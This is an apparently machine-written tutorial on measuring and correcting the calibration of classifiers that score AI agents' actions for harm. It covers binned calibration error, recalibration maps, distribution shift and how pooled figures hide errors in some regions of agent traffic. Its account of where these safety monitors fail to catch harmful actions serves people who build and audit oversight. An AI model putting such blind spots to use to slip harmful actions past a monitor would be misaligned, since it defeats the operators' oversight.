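# Measuring a classifier's calibration error region by region: equal-mass bins, rare positives and recalibration on new agent traffic

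## What a calibrated classifier promises and how calibration error is measured

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model returns and the frequencies people later observe. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. The same idea applies to a classifier that monitors AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, calling tools and sending messages. The classifier gives each action a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the action is positive. A positive is an item with the property the classifier looks for, such as harm. Harmful actions include deleting a database or leaking a password. If the classifier is calibrated, 20% of the actions it scores 0.2 are harmful.

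Agent traffic is the stream of actions that agents produce, and the base rate is the share of positives in it. A region is a part of the traffic treated as one distribution, such as all of one agent's actions, all calls to one type of tool, or one month of traffic.

### What goes wrong when 0.2 does not mean 20%

Operators usually set a threshold on the score and automatically block actions above it or escalate them to a human reviewer. The right threshold depends on the loss from each kind of error. Suppose that escalating a harmless action incurs a loss of 0.1 and letting a harmful one through incurs a loss of 0.9. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses these figures for carrying an umbrella and for getting wet. If an action is harmful with probability p, the expected loss is 0.9p from letting it through and 0.1(1 − p) from escalating it. The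 two are equal at p = 0.1, so the operator should escalate when p is 0.1 or higher. If the classifier is calibrated, applying this threshold to its scores is the best rule for an operator who has only the scores to go on, even if the classifier is far from the best possible predictor.

If only 5% of the actions scored 0.2 are harmful, the operator still escalates them at an average cost of 0.095 each, when letting them pass would have cost 0.045. Underestimating the risk does more damage. If 20% of the actions scored 0.05 are harmful, the rule lets them all through at an average cost of 0.18 each, four times what the operator expected. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) calls this failing silently, because nothing crashes.

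An operator with labelled actions can choose a threshold by trying several and counting the losses, which requires only a score that ranks actions well. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts) argues that calibration replaces the labels. If the scores of 10,000 unlabelled actions add up to 300, the operator of a calibrated classifier can expect about 300 harmful actions, and can work out the average loss at any threshold from the scores alone. This is most useful on a new agent's traffic, for which hardly any labels exist. But the operator also has the least reason to assume calibration there, because checking it takes labels too.

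### A property of the classifier and the distribution together

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, write the definition with the distribution in it. A classifier f is perfectly calibrated with respect to a distribution D if, for every score s,

E_D[Y | f(X) = s] = s

Here X is an action drawn from D, and Y is 1 if the action is positive and 0 if not. The left side is the share of positives among actions that receive the score s. The subscript matters because this share is an average over every kind of action with that score, weighted by how often each kind occurs in D.

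Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.2 to both deletions of temporary files and changes of access rights. The harmful share is 5% for the deletions and 35% for the access changes. The two occur equally often in the maker's data, so 20% of these actions are harmful overall, which matches the score exactly. A new agent makes nine such deletions for every access change. The harmful share among its actions scored 0.2 is therefore 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%, even though the classifier and the harm rate for each kind of action haven't changed.

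So the claim that a classifier is calibrated is incomplete until someone specifies the data it applies to. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly warns, in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, that a calibration tool's metrics may mislead if the data do not represent the population for which the device is intended.

Calibration also does not determine a single correct score for an action. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30%. Each forecaster groups tomorrow with a different set of days, and each forecast can match how often it rains on the days in its set.

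### Expected calibration error, by hand

The natural measure of miscalibration is the average distance between the score and the true positive rate at that score:

ECE_D(f) = E_D[ |E_D[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ]

Nobody can compute this directly from a finite sample, because scores are continuous and hardly any two actions share one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a paper that made the measure standard in deep learning, follow earlier work and sort the items into bins. With n items in all and n_b of them in bin b, the expected calibration error (ECE) becomes

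ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |mean score in b − positive rate in b|

The signed gap is the same difference without the absolute value: mean score minus positive rate, for one bin or for the whole sample. Above zero, the classifier overstates the probability. Here are 1,000 invented actions in three bins:

| Scores | Actions | Mean score | Harmful | Positive rate | Signed gap | Share × absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
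| 0 to 1/3 | 900 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.009 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 80 | 0.50 | 24 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.016 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 20 | 0.80 | 18 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.027. The mean score over all 1,000 actions is 0.074 and the base rate is 0.051, so the overall signed gap is +0.023. This gap is smaller than the ECE because the top bin errs in the opposite direction and cancels a little of the other bins' error. When every bin errs in the same direction, the ECE equals the size of the signed gap. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports this case in an audit of a small open model.

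The classifier is off by 20 percentage points in the middle bin, but the ECE is only 0.027 because nine tenths of the weight lies on actions that nobody would have escalated. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.20.

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with each bin's mean score on the horizontal axis and its positive rate on the vertical. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal where the classifier overstates the probability, as in the first two bins here, and above it where the classifier understates it. The diagram doesn't show how many items are in each bin, so a histogram of the scores belongs beside it.

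The table uses equal-width bins, which divide the range of scores into intervals of the same length. Equal-mass bins each hold about the same number of actions, and are made by sorting the actions by score and cutting the list at quantiles. With three equal-mass bins, the 1,000 actions would fall into groups of 333 or 334, and the top group would contain all 100 actions scored above 1/3 along with more than 200 lower-scored ones. This gives a different ECE for the same scores. Nandakishore reports results with equal-mass bins and with 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins.

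Besides making the sum possible, binning can keep ECE from jumping when the scores barely change. Gopalan and Hu criticize the exact, unbinned ECE for this sensitivity. Suppose a classifier returns 0.05 for every action, on traffic where 5% of actions are harmful. Its ECE is zero. If the scores of the harmful actions rise by 0.00001 and the others fall by as much, each score identifies its class perfectly. The positive rate is then 1 at the higher score and 0 at the lower, so the exact ECE rises to about 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. A bin from 0 to 0.1 would group all the actions together again and give an ECE of practically zero. Binned ECE is therefore coarser than the definition it approximates, and a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing the bins.

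A calibration error is easy to misread without knowing which event the probability refers to. Guo and colleagues compare top-label confidence, the probability a model gives its most likely answer, with how often that answer is right. For a yes/no classifier, a harm score of 0.2 is a "no" with confidence 0.8. If 5% of actions with that score are harmful, the "no" is right 95% of the time. The score is then 0.15 too high, while the confidence is 0.15 too low, so the error changes sign. Scores of 0.03 and 0.97 also land in the same bin, since both mean 97% confidence. Many published figures for models that choose among several options use top-label confidence, so a "positive" in them is a correct answer.

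### Calibration is not ranking

A classifier that returns the base rate, say 0.05, for every action is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless for choosing between actions, because it gives them all the same score. Under the 0.1 threshold above, it would never escalate anything.

Other measures detect this failure. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Average precision is the precision (the share of flagged items that are positive) averaged over the positives found as the threshold is lowered. The constant classifier has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, and an average precision equal to the base rate. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves them unchanged even though it ruins the calibration.

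An example from ICLR Blogposts shows that a model can separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones equally well with or without calibration. An image classifier is right on half of its inputs. A calibrated model that predicts whether the classifier is right gives 0.8 to half of the images and 0.2 to the other half, so keeping only the images above 0.5 yields 80% accuracy. An overconfident model gives the same two halves 0.9 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 again yields 80% accuracy, but choosing that threshold requires labels. A user who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted the overconfident scores would keep every image, since the scores average 0.8, and would get 50%.

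In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model on 116 texts, some of which contained prompt injections, instructions planted to hijack a language model. The AUROC was an excellent 0.982, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model caught only half of the injections, with no false alarms. A better threshold or recalibration can fix that, but neither could fix the same model's performance on unlawful clauses in German consumer contracts, where the AUROC was 0.784 and 0.5 was already the best threshold on the training sample.

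### Four recalibration maps

A recalibration map is a function g that turns a classifier's score s into a corrected probability g(s). It is fitted on labelled items not used in training, and the classifier does not change. Four maps are common in the literature. The first two work on the logit z = ln(s / (1 − s)), the logarithm of the odds.

Temperature scaling divides the logit z by one fitted number T, giving g(s) = σ(z / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts logits back into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. A score of 0.2 becomes 0.33 at T = 2 and 0.06 at T = 0.5. A score of 0.5 stays the same for any T. For a model with several options, the same T divides every option's logit.

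Platt scaling adds a shift b, so g(s) = σ(az + b), with a and b fitted by logistic regression. The shift lets it lower every score at once, including those at 0.5 and above.

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function g with the smallest squared error, Σ (g(s_i) − y_i)². The usual algorithm sorts the items by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the positive rate would otherwise fall.

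Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the positive rate among that bin's labelled items. The bins can be equal-width or equal-mass.

Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive a, keep the order of the scores and so do not change the AUROC of a yes/no classifier. Isotonic regression can create ties, and histogram binning can reverse the order of two bins. More flexible methods also need more labels. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order, but overfits more easily. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) found that smooth maps did better than those based on bins in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, none of which used agent traffic.

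Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. A recalibration map fitted on data from one distribution corrects the scores for that distribution.

### Shipped calibration and typed decision models

Most operators never fit a recalibration map. They use the classifier with its shipped calibration, meaning its calibration at release, which reflects the maker's data. Much of the recent evidence on how well that calibration holds on other data comes from typed decision models. These models take some material, such as a support ticket or the log of an agent's run, and one or more questions with a fixed set of answers. They return a probability for each answer and generate no text.

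Jev, from TypeSafe AI, is the commercial example. Deußer and colleagues describe the three types of question it answers: a choice among up to 255 options, a rating on a rubric of 2 to 10 levels, and a yes/no question, for which it returns the probability of yes. TypeSafe AI describes the probabilities as calibrated and advises customers to act automatically on confident answers and pass the rest to a person or a larger model. The company has not published the model's size, architecture or training data.

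Laya, from Convai Innovations, takes the same three types of question, but its weights are open, so anyone can inspect the calibration it ships with. According to Khan and Misri, the released file contains a table of temperatures, one for each combination of question type and number of options, and the software divides the logits by the matching entry. For yes/no questions the entry is 1.98, which raises a raw probability of 0.05 to 0.18, a large correction when positives are rare. The software also limits every entry to between 0.5 and 5, so it replaces the value stored for questions with eleven or more options, 0.1006, with 0.5. A second release, Laya Typed-Decisions, inherited the table, which overrides the temperatures that Convai Innovations had fitted for that release on a slice of its training data. Nandakishore reports that the company advises users in its model card to treat the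 confidence as uncalibrated.

Valid probabilities are not necessarily informative, either. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) sent 18,006 requests to each of two Laya releases and received a valid distribution every time, but the releases did no better than chance at picking the better of two answers. Neither Jev nor Laya is a dedicated safety classifier for agent actions, but an operator can ask either of them whether an action is harmful, get back a number such as 0.2, and apply a threshold to it.

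## Why calibration depends on the distribution, and what a pooled figure hides

An operator who uses a classifier as shipped applies scores fitted to the maker's traffic to different traffic. How the scores go wrong depends on what has changed. The joint distribution of an action X and its label Y factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

Label shift is a change in the base rate P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays fixed. Harmful actions become rarer or more common, but harmful and harmless actions each look the same as before. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of actions, while the probability that a given action is harmful stays fixed. Concept shift is a change in the probability that a given action is harmful.

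### Label shift

Developers often have a reason to train a classifier on data with a higher share of positives than it will encounter in use. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that developers deliberately train many medical scoring rules on classes that are more balanced than those in the clinic. Developers of safety classifiers also need enough harmful examples to train on, and live agent traffic may contain very few.

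Let π be the base rate in the maker's data and π′ the base rate in the new traffic. If the classifier is calibrated on the maker's data, Bayes' rule gives, for actions with score s,

s / (1 − s) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)]

The left side is the odds that such an action is harmful. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often harmful and harmless actions receive the score s. Under label shift each class looks the same as before, so the classifier gives it the same scores equally often and the likelihood ratio doesn't change. The equation for the new traffic therefore differs only in having π′ where the old one has π. Dividing the new equation by the old one gives

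new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

If the base rate falls from 20% to 1%, the prior odds of harm fall from 1/4 to 1/99, so the formula multiplies the odds at every score by 4/99, or about 0.040.

| Original score | Old odds | New odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
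| 0.99 | 99 | 4.0 | 0.80 |

An operator who wants to escalate actions with at least a 10% probability of harm should now escalate only those with an original score of about 0.73 or more. Without the correction, the operator would also escalate the actions scored 0.20, of which only 1% are harmful.

The formula adds ln(4/99), about −3.2, to every score's logit, which is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −3.2. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and here 0.5 has to become 0.039.

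Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, credits the general version of the formula to Saerens and colleagues (2002) and notes that users of logistic regression knew a special case by 1979. The formula also works for a classifier that was never calibrated, if the operator applies it to observed positive rates instead of the scores. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove that the odds of a positive change by the same factor in every bin of scores. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) similarly combines a recalibration map for the old traffic with a correction function that relates the old probabilities to the new ones.

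The correction can magnify existing calibration errors. In the table, original scores of 0.95 and 0.99 differ by only 0.04, but the corrected probabilities differ by 0.37. If the maker's calibration was slightly off at the top of the range, the corrected scores there may be badly off. Podkopaev and Ramdas derive an error bound that grows with the ratio between the two classes' weights, where a class's weight is its new share divided by its old share. Here the weights are 0.99/0.80 for harmless actions and 0.01/0.20 for harmful ones, a ratio of almost 25.

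The formula also holds only if P(X | Y) hasn't changed. Flores and colleagues defend this assumption for medicine with the causal argument that a disease produces the same symptoms whether it is rare or common. The assumption is harder to believe for a new agent. Suppose most harmful actions in the maker's data are crude, such as deleting a database, while the new agent mostly does harm by sending data out through an approved tool. More of its harmful actions will then receive low scores. If they receive a score of 0.20 five times as often as the maker's harmful actions did, the likelihood ratio at that score is five times as high, and 4.8% of the actions there are harmful instead of the 1% in the table. The harmless actions may differ as well, since an agent that does legitimate system administration will run many commands that look dangerous.

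AUROC compares the scores of a random positive and a random negative. Label shift doesn't change the distribution of scores within either class, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Tasche points out that a changed AUROC therefore rules out label shift. But an unchanged AUROC doesn't prove label shift, and measuring AUROC on new traffic requires labels.

### Covariate shift

The new agent in the earlier example mostly deleted temporary files, and this covariate shift made a score of 0.2 too high. Covariate shift can also make a score too low. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.3 both to restarting a service, which is harmful 10% of the time, and to editing its configuration, which is harmful 50% of the time. In the maker's data the two are equally common at this score, so 30% of the actions there are harmful and the score is right. If configuration edits make up 90% of a new agent's actions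 at this score, the true rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 46%, even though each kind of action is harmful as often as before. An operator with a threshold of 0.4 would still let all these actions through, and almost half of them are harmful.

Tasche nevertheless calls covariate shift "rather benign in principle". A classifier that returned the true probability for each input, 0.1 for restarts and 0.5 for edits, would stay calibrated on any mix of the two. But ordinary calibration also allows scores that average over inputs with different risks, and those scores can become miscalibrated when the mix changes.

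Multicalibration is stricter than ordinary calibration but less strict than requiring the true probability for every input. It requires a classifier to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) cites earlier work proving that a multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated under covariate shift if the collection of groups is large enough. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) also derives guarantees for a new distribution from multicalibration on the old one. Roughly, the groups must capture how much more or less common each input becomes. For example, a classifier calibrated separately on restarts and on edits stays calibrated if only the proportion between them changes, but it may not if the edits themselves shift from minor settings to access controls.

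An operator without such a classifier can reweight the old labelled items. Each item with input x gets the weight w(x) = P′(x) / P(x), its frequency in the new traffic divided by its frequency in the old. In the example, restarts get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and edits a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The reweighted harm rate at the score of 0.3 is then

0.5 × 0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 50% = 46%

All the labels in this calculation come from the old traffic. The new traffic supplies only counts of each kind of action.

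Real inputs are long logs that hardly ever repeat, so their frequencies can't be estimated by counting. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes a method by Park and colleagues (2020) that trains a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and turns its output into weights. Podkopaev and Ramdas expect estimating these weights to be harder than correcting label shift, because w(x) is usually a continuous function of many variables. For a yes/no classifier under label shift, the only unknown is the new base rate. Reweighting also requires every kind of input in the new traffic to occur in the old traffic. If the new agent uses a tool that the maker's data never included, there are no old labels for those inputs to reweight.

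### Concept shift

A command that drops every table in a database is routine in a test environment that an agent rebuilds each night, but in production it can destroy a company's records. If the classifier is given only the command, it returns the same score in both places, and no single score is right for both. The right score can also depend on a company's rules, since sending customer records to an outside contractor may be normal work at one firm and a serious breach at another.

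Label shift also changes P(Y | X), but by an amount that Bayes' rule determines, whereas concept shift can change it in any way. Concept shift may also be undetectable from unlabelled traffic. For example, two deployments can have the same commands in the same proportions, and identical score histograms, but very different harm rates.

Whether a change counts as a concept shift depends on what the classifier's input includes. If it includes the environment's name and the rules that apply there, the same command produces different inputs in test and in production, so moving an agent between the two is a covariate shift. The user of a typed decision model can add this information to the input, but it helps only if the model has learned to use it.

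### Which shifts an operator can correct without new labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in general, perfect knowledge of the old labelled distribution and the new input distribution determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y | X). Label shift is a sufficient assumption, and so is covariate shift if all the new inputs lie within the range of the old ones. If P(Y | X) can change arbitrarily, new labels are needed. The same holds for calibration. Moreo proves that a perfect solution to any one of three problems (calibrating a classifier, estimating the base rate and predicting accuracy) also solves the other two.

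So an operator can correct label shift and covariate shift without new labels, but not concept shift. However, the operator has to know which shift has occurred, and unlabelled data may fit more than one. Garg and colleagues prove this with two overlapping bell curves, but a simpler example with two scores also shows it. Suppose a classifier gives half of the actions in the maker's data a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and both scores are calibrated. On a new agent's traffic, 68% of actions score 0.2 and 32% score 0.8.

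If this is a covariate shift between two kinds of action, the scores are still right. The new base rate is 0.68 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 39.2%.

If the change is a label shift, 80% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones still score 0.8, as in the maker's data. For 32% of all new actions to score 0.8, the base rate must be 20%, since 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. The base rate was 50% in the maker's data, so the formula multiplies all odds by 1/4. A score of 0.2 should therefore become about 0.06, and a score of 0.8 should become 0.5.

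The same unlabelled traffic is therefore consistent with a harm rate of either 80% or 50% among actions scored 0.8. Labelling a few dozen of those actions would usually be enough to tell which rate is right.

Even knowing the true base rate may not be enough to determine the corrected scores. Tasche studies this problem in credit risk, where a bank often has an estimate of how many borrowers will default but doesn't know which ones. Suppose the operator in the example learns that the base rate is 20%. The label-shift correction gives 0.06 and 0.5, which average 20% over the new traffic. But multiplying both original scores by 0.51 gives 0.10 and 0.41, which also average 20%. Tasche shows that each such method corresponds to a different assumption about how the distribution shifted.

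Methods that avoid labelling therefore depend on an assumption that the operator can't check without labels. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimates the new base rate, and *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates the calibration error itself. Both assume label shift, an assumption that real data typically do not satisfy, according to the 2023 paper. Podkopaev and Ramdas call reasoning about uncertainty on new data "hopeless" without information about the type of shift.

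A new agent can easily bring all three shifts at once, since it may fail more or less often, use other tools and work under other rules. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) gives some evidence on how much label shift alone explains. Cao tested a model that predicts from the first steps of a coding agent's run whether the run will succeed. Cao trained it on nine agents, applied it to a tenth, and corrected its probabilities with the odds formula and the tenth agent's true success rate. Over all ten agents, this cut the signed gap for predictions of failure from 0.106 to 0.042. For predictions of success, the gap barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.017. Three combinations of an agent and a type of prediction still had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142. The model predicts outcomes and isn't a safety classifier, but the correction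 used the exact base rate, which an operator would have to estimate.

### How errors cancel in a pooled figure

Pooled ECE, the ECE computed on all regions together, can be zero even though the classifier is wrong in every region. If the regions share the same bin edges, it can never exceed the average of the regional ECEs weighted by region size. To see why, let S_kb be the sum of score minus label Y over the items from region k in bin b. With n items in all and n_k in region k, the two quantities are

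pooled ECE = (1/n) Σ_b |Σ_k S_kb|

weighted mean of regional ECEs = Σ_k (n_k/n) × ECE_k = (1/n) Σ_b Σ_k |S_kb|

By the triangle inequality, |Σ_k S_kb| ≤ Σ_k |S_kb| in every bin, and summing over the bins gives the result. The two figures are equal only if no bin contains two regions that err in opposite directions.

In the following invented case, the classifier gives every action a score of 0.20:

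| Traffic | Actions | Harmful | Positive rate | Signed gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar agents | 8,000 | 1,400 | 17.5% | +0.025 | 0.025 |
| New agent | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pooled | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The weighted mean of the regional ECEs is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04, but the pooled ECE is 0. The classifier overstates the risk from the familiar agents and understates the risk from the new one, and the two errors cancel at this mix. If the new agent grows to 60% of the traffic, the overall positive rate becomes 25% and the pooled ECE rises to 0.05, although neither region has changed.

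No recalibration map that takes only the score can fix this, because it must map 0.20 to a single value, which can't be both 0.175 and 0.30. The operator needs a separate map for the new agent, or a classifier that distinguishes the two kinds of traffic.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for this kind of cancellation without choosing regions in advance. In a simulation, they divided 10,000 points into three clusters and set the true logit one unit below the classifier's logit in one cluster, equal to it in another and one unit above it in the third. At a score of 0.5, the true probabilities are then 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. The classifier looked close to calibrated in the pooled reliability diagram, but the diagrams for the separate clusters showed large errors.

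They then tested 12 language models on four benchmarks of exam questions and human preferences, none of which contained agent traffic. For each of the 48 combinations, they trained a small network to place inputs close together if the model erred on them in the same direction, and used it to find one region where the model was overconfident and one where it was underconfident. In 18 of the 48, calibration error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than on the whole test set. The worse region contained 41% of the test items on average in these 18 cases. Picking the worse of two regions inflates the difference somewhat, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured it on items they hadn't used to train the network.

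A pooled figure can hide a problem even when no errors cancel. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports how far a classifier's confidence exceeded its accuracy in groups defined by ethnicity and education. The classifier was overconfident in every listed group, by 0.017 to 0.116. An average over the groups would show overconfidence but greatly understate it in the worst group. Errors in small regions are the easiest to miss. If the new agent in the table made up 2% of the traffic, its error of 0.10 would add only 0.002 to the weighted mean.

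Comparing the regions' ECEs can also mislead when their base rates differ. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) compares a mean score of 0.49 where the true rate is 0.50 with a mean score of 0.0001 where the true rate is 0.01. The absolute gaps are almost equal, 0.01 and 0.0099, but the second score is too low by a factor of 100. A region with few positives can therefore have a small ECE even when its scores are useless. Similarly, a falling ECE in production may mean only that positives have become rarer.

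### When each region has its own bins

The inequality can fail if the regions don't share bin edges. This happens easily with equal-mass bins, because cutting each region at its own quantiles gives each region different edges. Suppose there are two regions of 400 actions each, and the analyst uses two equal-mass bins for every calculation:

| Score | Actions in region A | Actions in region B | Positive rate |
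|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 200 | 90% |

In region A, the upper bin contains the actions scored 0.3 and 0.5. Their mean score is 0.4 and their positive rate is 40%, so the gap is zero. Region B has the same group in its lower bin, so the gap there is also zero. The actions at 0.1 and 0.9 are scored correctly, so both regional ECEs are zero.

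For the pooled traffic, the median falls between 0.3 and 0.5. The lower bin now has a mean score of 0.20 and a positive rate of 25%, and the upper bin has a mean score of 0.70 and a positive rate of 65%. The pooled ECE is 0.05, higher than in either region, because the pooled bins reveal errors that the regional bins hid. To compare the figures, an analyst can compute the quantile edges once, on the pooled traffic, and use them in every region. The inequality then holds again, but the bins no longer contain equal numbers of examples within each region.

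Even when every region uses the same bin edges, a weighted mean of the regional ECEs above the pooled ECE doesn't prove that calibration differs between regions. Randomly splitting a perfectly calibrated classifier's traffic would usually produce such a gap, because chance errors are larger in small samples and partly cancel when the samples are combined.

### When the pooled figure is the right one

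Pooled ECE measures the average error over a fixed mix of traffic, which is sometimes what an operator needs to know. An operator might send all agents' actions to one review team, use one threshold and assign the same losses everywhere. In the example with the new agent, the scores of the 10,000 actions add up to 2,000, which is the number of harmful actions, so the regional errors cancel in the workload as they do in the ECE. Separate figures for each agent would then add little for planning the team's size or for comparing two classifiers on the same stable traffic.

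The pooled figure also has the least sampling noise, because every label counts towards it. If the operator labels 500 of the 10,000 actions at random, the standard error of the overall positive rate is about 0.018. Only about 100 of those labels are for the new agent's actions, so the standard error of its positive rate is larger, about 0.046. The new agent's gap of 0.10 is only about twice that standard error.

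But an operator usually knows which agent took an action and can use that. Suppose that escalating a harmless action carries a loss of 0.25 and missing a harmful one a loss of 0.75, which puts the escalation threshold at 0.25. An operator who relies on the pooled calibration lets every action through, since all of them score 0.20, and this is the right decision for the familiar agents. The new agent's actions are harmful with probability 0.3, so letting one through has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, while escalating it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. Over 2,000 actions the difference adds up to 100, equal to the loss from missing about 133 harmful actions.

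## Equal-width and equal-mass bins when positives are rare

Bin edges can also hide a calibration error within a single region. The risk is greatest when positives are rare, because almost all scores are close to zero. If a classifier's scores average 0.01, at most 10% can be 0.1 or higher, since a larger share would push the average above 0.01. Ten equal-width bins therefore put at least 90% of the actions in the first bin.

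### Two errors that cancel in one wide bin

Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 actions only three different scores. Multiplying each score by its number of actions gives the number of harmful actions that the scores predict:

| Score | Actions | Harmful actions predicted | Harmful actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.010 | 4,900 | 49 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The base rate is 104 in 10,000, or 1.04%. With ten equal-width bins, the first bin runs from 0 to 0.1 and contains the 9,900 actions scored 0.001 or 0.010. The scores there sum to 54, and 54 of the actions are harmful, so the gap is zero. The other 100 actions, all scored 0.5, have a bin to themselves. Half are harmful, so that gap is also zero and the ECE is 0.

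But the classifier understates the risk at 0.001 by a factor of four and overstates it at 0.010 by more than 40%. Two equal-mass bins separate these errors. The lower bin contains the 5,000 actions scored 0.001, with 5 harmful actions predicted and 20 found, a signed gap of (5 − 20)/5,000 = −0.003. The upper bin contains the rest, with 99 predicted and 84 found, a gap of +0.003. The ECE is 0.003, which here is also the exact calibration error.

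An ECE of 0.003 is substantial at this base rate, where a classifier that returned 0 for every action would have an ECE of only 0.0104. The error would also mislead an operator who reviews every action scored 0.010 or higher and lets the rest through. Based on the scores, the operator would expect 5 harmful actions among the 5,000 unreviewed ones, but there are 20.

### An error in the tail that equal-mass bins miss

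If the scores stay the same but the numbers of harmful actions found change to 5, 64 and 35, the score of 0.001 is now right, 0.010 is too low, and 0.5 is too high by 15 percentage points.

This error doesn't show up with two equal-mass bins. The lower bin has 5 harmful actions predicted and 5 found, the upper bin has 99 predicted and 99 found, and the ECE is 0. It does show up with ten equal-width bins, because the 100 high scores are again in a separate bin. That bin has 50 predicted and 35 found, a gap of (50 − 35)/100 = +0.15. The first bin has 54 predicted and 69 found, and the ECE is 0.003.

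Ten equal-mass bins recover most of the error. If the harmful actions with tied scores are spread evenly over the bins, the ECE is about 0.0024. But the top bin mixes the 100 actions scored 0.5 with 900 scored 0.010. Its mean score is 0.059 and its positive rate is 0.047, so its point in a reliability diagram lies close to the diagonal. The diagram therefore wouldn't show that only 35% of the 100 high-scoring actions are harmful, and an operator who blocks every action with a predicted probability of harm of at least 40% would block all of them.

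Equal-mass bins thus separate the crowded low scores but can blur the small group of high scores, where many operators put their thresholds. The simplest remedy is to check the tail separately by comparing the predicted and actual numbers of harmful actions among all actions above the operator's threshold. In the tail example, the classifier predicted 50 harmful actions and the analyst found 35. If the classifier were calibrated, the count would have a standard deviation of 5, so 35 is three standard deviations too low. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 45%. The analyst should fix the threshold before looking at the labels, because trying many cut-offs will turn up a large gap by chance.

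Squaring the gaps also makes a tail error more visible. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) uses squared gaps in its experiments because they are more sensitive to extremely poor scores, which tend to do more harm. The low-score and tail examples both have an exact ECE of 0.003, but the root mean squared gap is 0.003 in the low-score example and 0.015 in the tail example.

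### Why ECE is biased upwards

More equal-mass bins would also isolate the tail. With 10,000 actions, this takes 100 bins of 100 actions each. But small bins make the ECE larger even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, because the positive rate in each bin differs from the true rate by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

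The size of the effect follows from the variance of a yes/no label. An action with a correct score s has a label with variance s(1 − s). Divide n actions into K bins of n/K each. For a calibrated classifier, the expected squared gap in a bin is the bin's average of s(1 − s), divided by n/K. Averaging over the bins gives

expected squared error = (K/n) × average of s(1 − s)

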